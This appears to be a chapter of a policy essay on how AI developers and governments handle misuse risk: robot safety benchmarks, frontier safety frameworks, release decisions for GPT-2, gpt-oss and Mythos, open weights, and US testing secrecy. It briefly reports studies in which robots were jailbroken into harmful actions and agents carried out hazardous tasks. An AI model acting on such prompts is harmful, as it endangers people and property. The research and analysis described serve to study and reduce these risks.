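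*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test this kind of judgement. It presents models with undesirable situations based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The best version, which followed a written set of rules, agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be cases where the model was too cautious rather than dangerous.

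AI agents may fail to refuse a task even when they recognise that it is dangerous. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 750 tasks in simulated homes, including many that would endanger people or property. When the instructions were detailed, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks.

Both of these tests concern accidents at least as much as deliberate misuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) studied deliberate misuse directly. The researchers tried to make a self-driving model, a wheeled vehicle and a commercial robot dog carry out harmful actions, and their attacks often succeeded on every task they tried.

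All three studies used models that are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current robots. Their methods remain useful, and a developer could combine them by testing a finished robot with both careless and hostile users. The test should include the robot's hardware limits, because a cap on speed or force would still work after someone had prompted the model to take a harmful action.

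## From findings to a decision about release

If testers foresee that a robot could be misused, developers can limit its speed. Developers can also add safeguards such as filters, restrict who may use a model, postpone its release or never release it. The right choice depends on who would misuse the model, how, and whether the developer could still intervene after release.

### Choosing a response

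NIST wants developers to decide in advance which mitigations each dangerous capability would require. Once red teams have tested the safeguards, the developer estimates the "residual risk" that remains with them in place. If that risk is too high, NIST advises changing or delaying the planned release.

NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year and would tolerate at most 60 successes. Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts would let 50 through, within the limit. But if attackers share what they learn and the safeguards soon stop only 90%, 100 would succeed. To stay within the limit, the developer would need better safeguards or fewer users from the start.

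Restricting access works well for hacking abilities, because a developer can identify many of those who would use them for defence, such as software companies. It works less well for persuasion, since almost anyone may have a good reason to want a persuasive text. For persuasion, changing the product is easier, for instance by stopping a chatbot from raising politics unprompted.

Delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the time, perhaps to repair the flaws the model has found. Withholding a model also achieves little if someone can steal it. NIST therefore advises against developing a model whose safety depends on confidentiality until the developer has dealt with the risk of theft.

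Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, since they can only change the model itself or decide whether and when to publish it.

### Thresholds and levels of risk

Many leading developers have tried to settle some of these choices in advance. After the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety policies. Zhang describes these as nested if-then commitments. If a model's capabilities cross a threshold, the company applies the safeguards it has specified for that level. Crossing a lower threshold might restrict the model to verified users, and crossing a higher one might rule out a public release. The main advantage is that the company decides what to do before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

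Whether a model crosses a capability threshold only partly determines its risk, which also depends on how many people can use it, how many of them want to cause harm, and how good the defences are. A model that excels at finding software flaws is much less dangerous when only 50 vetted companies can use it than when anyone can download it for free, although it has crossed the same threshold in both cases. A model below every threshold can still do a lot of harm if it makes fraud slightly easier for a very large number of people.

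Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want companies to first set a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept, and then pair each measure of danger with a measure of how well safeguards must work. Suppose a company would accept a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe, and a new model would create a 5% chance without safeguards. Safeguards that removed 90% of the risk would reduce the chance to 0.5%, but safeguards that removed half would leave it at 2.5%, above the company's limit. A policy that promises only "strong safeguards" could allow either.

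Nobody can estimate the 5% reliably. Developers can measure capabilities before release much more easily than risk, so a capability threshold is still a reasonable trigger for action. But the developer should explain why it chose that threshold and roughly how much risk it thinks would remain. Even an approximate risk tolerance would help outsiders notice if the developer later relaxed its standards.

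Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. This is a serious gap in documents meant to anticipate misuse, because a company can follow its policy and still miss a danger that the policy does not mention.

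Most of the policies also left important decisions to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider" in their passages on pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they follow a framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped to design. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company is careless. It is more damaging that much of the shortfall is in things at least one competitor has already done. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

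### GPT-2, gpt-oss and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released a larger version in May, another in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

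OpenAI studied misuse with outside researchers in the intervening months, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the largest version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already available, so the last stage seemed to add little. Two researchers from Brown University had also built their own copy of the largest model with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it in August, so OpenAI could no longer prevent people from using a model of this kind.

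Fears that GPT-2 would be misused seem to have been exaggerated. Propagandists and fraudsters did take up language models once better ones existed, although the covert campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in 2024 found few readers. OpenAI had anticipated the right kinds of misuse but expected them several years too soon. Staging the release had few drawbacks, and it gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text.

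OpenAI faced a harder decision before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Users could remove the model's safeguards, so the company studied how dangerous a capable adversary could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this worst-case version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risks. They also found that gpt-oss might offer slightly, but not substantially, more biological capability than existing open-weight models.

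This was the right version of the model to assess, but its margin below OpenAI's leading closed model was narrow on at least one measure. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on a test of practical biological knowledge. The conclusion also depended on the methods available in 2025, and someone may later find a better way to adapt the same weights.

Anthropic made a third kind of decision in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing. It was concerned because the model had already found flaws in real software. Anthropic could still expand access or end it, and it later released another powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

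| | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss (2025) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Biological and cyber misuse | Attacks on software |
| Main evidence | Samples of text and forecasts | Tests of a worst-case version | Flaws the model had found |
| Decision | Publish in four stages | Publish the weights | Restrict to selected partners |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | No | Yes |

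Releasing GPT-2 gradually let OpenAI postpone the next stage, but it couldn't undo a stage it had already completed, so the approach was less flexible than it looks. Anthropic sensibly kept control of the model for which the evidence of danger was strongest, but this meant that one company decided which defenders would get help first.

### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights object that if all the best models are closed, a few companies decide who can use them, at what price and in which countries. They also argue that wide access improves defence, because more people can examine systems, find flaws and do safety research. A volunteer who maintains an important program could have used an open version of Mythos on the day of its release, without waiting for Anthropic to choose them as a partner.

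Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, whereas a defender has to protect against every possible route. Defenders also cannot fully trust today's AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. He cites early polling suggesting that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. Such polls are weak evidence, but little better evidence is available. Mosk's encouraging results from Project Glasswing concern a model that attackers did not have, so they cannot show what would have happened after an open release, when every criminal could have used the model on the same day.

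Keeping a model closed gives defenders a limited amount of time. Zhang cites an estimate from Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap applies to hacking, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The value of Anthropic's decision depends on how much of their software defenders repair before then.

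The argument for open weights is strongest for models that would add little to what attackers can already do, even with their safeguards removed. Most models are probably like this, and restricting them would burden researchers and small companies for little gain in security. The argument for waiting is stronger for a model that would give many attackers a substantially new ability, because delaying a release does less damage than making one that nobody can reverse. As a compromise, NIST suggests that the developer first offer the model through an API, learn how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

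According to Zhang, government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

### What outsiders can require

NIST's guideline, known as AI 800-1, is the most detailed official account of how a developer should get from a foreseen misuse to a decision. It has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risks.
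2. Plan how to manage them.
3. Protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of each planned release.
5. Mitigate the risk before release.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

The guideline is voluntary and unfinished. NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and has not published a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still lists its status as "processing consultation". The draft also cites a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked within days of the draft's publication.

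The EU has more power over developers. Its code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a company that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. They must also report on a model's risks before putting it on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

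California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state cannot block a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

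Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as violating a company's own framework. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that makes precise promises is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Regulators could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain at a minimum, as the EU's code does.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners",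 whom the government helps to select.

The 30 days therefore come before a release like Project Glasswing, and the public may have to wait much longer. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

| Rule | Legal status | What happens before release | Can the authority stop a release? |
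|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Developer assesses and reduces misuse risk | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Developer reports to the AI Office | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing the model |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developer publishes its framework and a report | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Government may get up to 30 days' access | No |

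The Commerce Department's testing centre has no power to stop releases either. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which drafted AI 800-1, and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the centre agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington but notes that neither companies nor other officials have to act on its findings.

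### Secret rules and an agency that stopped publishing

Tests that cannot stop a release can still inform the public, but only if someone publishes the results. CNN reports that CAISI deleted its announcement of the May agreements within days, at the White House's request. According to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials then told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the executive order.

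The administration announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when testing would begin. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

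Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had already shown the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies, which can prepare for a review whose rules their competitors have not seen.

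The White House plan for vetting AI models would exempt lower-cost open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). That would spare some small developers a review. The exemption would make sense if those models were well behind the frontier, but outsiders cannot check whether it depends on capability or only on price.

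A lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who received copies, described the framework as "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

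There are also concerns about the testing centre's independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

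Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether political pressure had changed a finding.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related problem in the executive order. The NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres should assess the tests, because they already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for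 partners. This is practical because it would add outside scrutiny without making the benchmarks public.

### What to publish

The government has good reason to keep its test questions private, as Gray Swan does, and a realistic hacking test might also reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. But these reasons do not justify hiding who runs the tests, what abilities they cover, how companies can challenge a result or how the government chooses trusted partners, because an attacker would learn little from that information.

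The AP compares AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison shows what the public is missing, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack, while crash data do not help anyone cause a crash. In its draft, NIST allows for this risk by asking developers to publish as much as they can without endangering the public, and to share sensitive details only with suitable authorities.

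The hardest cases are discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK without putting users at risk because nobody had deployed the scheme. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were more guarded about other weaknesses they had reported to the government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA wanted the companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

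In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If there were a 10% chance each month that someone else would find the same weakness, the chance of that happening within a year would be about 72%. Pausing research would not reduce that chance much if other groups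 kept working, and it would leave defenders with less time to design replacements.

Temporary secrecy is still reasonable, because replacing a widely used cryptographic scheme can take years, while an attacker could start using a published method much sooner. But it may become permanent. A small group may also overlook its own errors, and the work on AES showed how long even experts can take to check an attack. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, which an unpublished weakness could make easier.

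Goldwasser's position is therefore more convincing than either immediate publication or a pause. The companies could give the details to independent cryptographers in several countries and to the people who maintain the affected schemes, and agree on a publication date that could be postponed only because of a specific, stated danger. They could also publicly name the schemes people should stop adopting right away, since that warning would help defenders much more than it would help an attacker who still had to find the method.
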